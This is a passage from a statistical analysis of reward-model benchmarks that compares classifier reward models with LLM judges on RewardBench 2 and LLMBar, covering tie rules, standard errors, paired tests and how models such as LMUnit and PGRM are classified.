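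Overlapping prompts are therefore unlikely to explain why Skywork's classifiers led RewardBench. If the classifiers were fitted to the benchmark, it is more likely because their developers chose data and settings by benchmark score. Generative judges can have either problem too, since Chen and colleagues took part of their judge's training data from the same Skywork collection.

### How prompts and tie rules affect the judges

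A judge's score depends on what evaluators ask it to do. Because nobody has settled on the best way to prompt a judge, Malik and colleagues tried asking judges to choose among four answers and to rate each answer separately, then published the better result.

Publishing the better of each judge's results from two prompt formats favors the judges. Suppose both formats work equally well and each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, a typical figure for Precise IF. If the errors were independent, the higher score would exceed the true one by about 2.1 points on average. The real effect should be smaller because both formats use the same test prompts, so they share much of their error. It would be smaller still if the researchers chose each judge's format by its overall score. Luck in selecting the format could therefore explain at most about two points of the judges' 8.7-point lead on Precise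 IF. Any further gain from the better format is real, since users can also try two prompts and keep the better one.

Seeing all four answers together probably helps judges too. If only one answer has an emoji after every sentence, the contrast makes the constraint easier to notice. A classifier scores each answer without seeing the others. But the judge has to keep track of four texts and may favor an answer because of its position.

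Ratings often produce ties, while a classifier's decimal scores almost never do, so the rule for counting ties can matter a lot. In an invented example, a judge rates the compliant answer highest on 70 of 160 prompts, ties it with one other answer for first place on 40, and prefers a violating answer on 50. The judge's accuracy is 44% if ties count as wrong and 69% if they count as correct.

| Rule for ties | Score |
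|---|---|
| A tie counts as a loss | 43.8% |
| A two-way tie earns half a point | 56.3% |
| A tie counts as a win | 68.8% |

The partial credit that Malik and colleagues gave for ties equals the average score from breaking ties at random, so it is a fair rule when a system has to return one answer. A judge that rates every answer 8 would score 25%, the same as guessing. Counting ties as losses would give that judge zero, although it never preferred a wrong answer.

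The providers' safety filters may have interfered with some requests to the commercial judges in the Safety domain. That would lower the judges' scores there but should not affect their scores on Precise IF.

### What 160 prompts can show

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.3 on Precise IF, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 61.9. Precise IF has 160 prompts, so the difference is seven correct choices, 106 against 99.

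Another 160 prompts of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets a share p of n prompts right, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.74 points for the classifier and 3.84 for the judge. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√(3.74² + 3.84²) ≈ 5.4 points

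The classifier leads by 4.4 points, but a 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 6 points in the judge's favor to 15 points in the classifier's, so the scores don't establish which model is better.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same prompts. Some constraints are probably easy for both and others hard for both, and prompts that both models get right or both get wrong do nothing to separate them. A paired test focuses on the prompts where only one model is right. Let b be the number that only the classifier gets right and c the number that only the judge gets right. Then b − c = 7, and the standard error of the difference is

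√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the classifier's and the judge's errors were unrelated, the two models would disagree on about 74 prompts, and the standard error would again be 5.4 points. If they disagreed on only 27 prompts, with the classifier right on 17 and the judge on 10, the standard error would be 3.2 points. A paired test is more precise when models tend to fail on the same prompts. The test requires prompt-level results, which the Stanford database of responses to RewardBench 2 provides.

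A seven-prompt lead probably wouldn't be statistically significant even in a paired test. At the usual 5% level, it would be significant only if the models disagreed on nine prompts or fewer. The classifier got 54 prompts wrong, so the judge would have to get at least 53 of those wrong too.

The judges' average lead is less fragile. If the 21 models were independent samples from their families, the 8.7-point lead would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because seven of the classifiers come from Skywork and every model was tested on the same prompts.

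Retraining a classifier can also change its score. Skywork's Gemma classifier fell from 40.3 to 37.5 on Precise IF between versions 0.1 and 0.2, even though about 94% of the training pairs stayed the same.

LLMBar's smallest subsets are much noisier. Manual has 46 pairs, so each is worth 2.2 points, and a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 7.4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 10 points if we treat their scores as independent. GPTOut, with 47 pairs, is about as noisy.

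The DPO models' 10-point average lead over classifiers on Manual amounts to fewer than five of the subset's 46 pairs. Averaging over eight or nine models reduces the noise from individual models, but not the noise from the choice of pairs. By contrast, the 15.3-point gap between Skywork's Gemma classifier and GPT-4o on all 456 Chat Hard pairs is more than six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

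### LMUnit and PGRM

A family's average also depends on which models are counted in it, and two model lines on RewardBench 2 are hard to classify. One is LMUnit, which Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) designed to score answers against "unit tests". Each test is a plain-language criterion, such as whether the answer explains how a change in regulation might affect the use of drones.

LMUnit reads the test, the prompt and the answer, and can write an explanation before scoring. Its output layer then assigns a probability P(k) to each possible score k from 0 to 6. Instead of printing the most likely score, LMUnit returns the average weighted by these probabilities:

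score = Σ k · P(k)

LMUnit can separate answers that would tie under whole-number ratings, because it averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, it scores them 4.4 and 4.1. A judge that printed the most likely rating would give both a 4.

Training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary language modeling loss on explanations and scores. The second is the squared difference between the model's score and a known rating. The third is the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs, with an added term that reduces the gap between the scores when two answers are equally good.

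Malik and colleagues count LMUnit as a judge, while Wen and colleagues count it as a classifier. Both labels are defensible. Like a judge, LMUnit takes a written criterion and uses an ordinary output layer, but it returns a decimal score and its training partly uses the same loss as the classifiers.

LMUnit also scores higher without written reasoning. When the 70-billion-parameter version wrote an explanation before scoring, its average over three benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 70.0, and its RewardBench score fell from 91.6 to 83.8. Further training to prefer explanations that led to correct scores raised the average only to 71.1. LMUnit's high rank among the judges is therefore poor evidence that written reasoning helps.

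Saad-Falcon and colleagues also fitted one version of their model to RewardBench. RewardBench items don't come with criteria, so they used eight general tests and learned a weight for each from half of the benchmark. This raised the score from 90.5 to 93.5. They compare the procedure to tuning settings on the test set, but report that the benefit carried over to held-out items.

The other hard case is PGRM, which Databricks introduced in August 2025 as "the Promptable Reward Model". The name suggests that users can give it written instructions, as they can with a judge, but Malik and colleagues do not mark it as a judge. If it returns a number without writing a verdict, it falls between the families, like LMUnit and Nvidia's scalar model that reads principles.

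Relabeling these models changes some of the gaps between families on RewardBench 2. In the table below, positive numbers mean the judges lead. LMUnit counts as two models because the leaderboard includes one version built on Qwen and one built on Llama.

| Treatment of the unclear models | Precise IF | Focus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | +8.7 | −4.6 | +2.7 |
| LMUnit counted as a classifier | +8.6 | −8.6 | +0.7 |
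| PGRM counted as a judge | +8.7 | −3.9 | +3.2 |
| LMUnit and PGRM left out | +9.9 | −8.3 | +1.6 |

The judges' lead on Precise IF hardly depends on which models count as judges. But their overall lead nearly disappears if LMUnit counts as a classifier, because its two versions have the highest overall scores of any judges. Moving LMUnit also has a large effect on Focus, where both versions score about 97, close to the best classifiers, while the four prompted judges average 85.7.

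LMUnit's rank also depends on the benchmark. Its Qwen version beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama classifier from Malik and colleagues by 12.5 points on Precise IF but ranks below it on IF-RewardBench.
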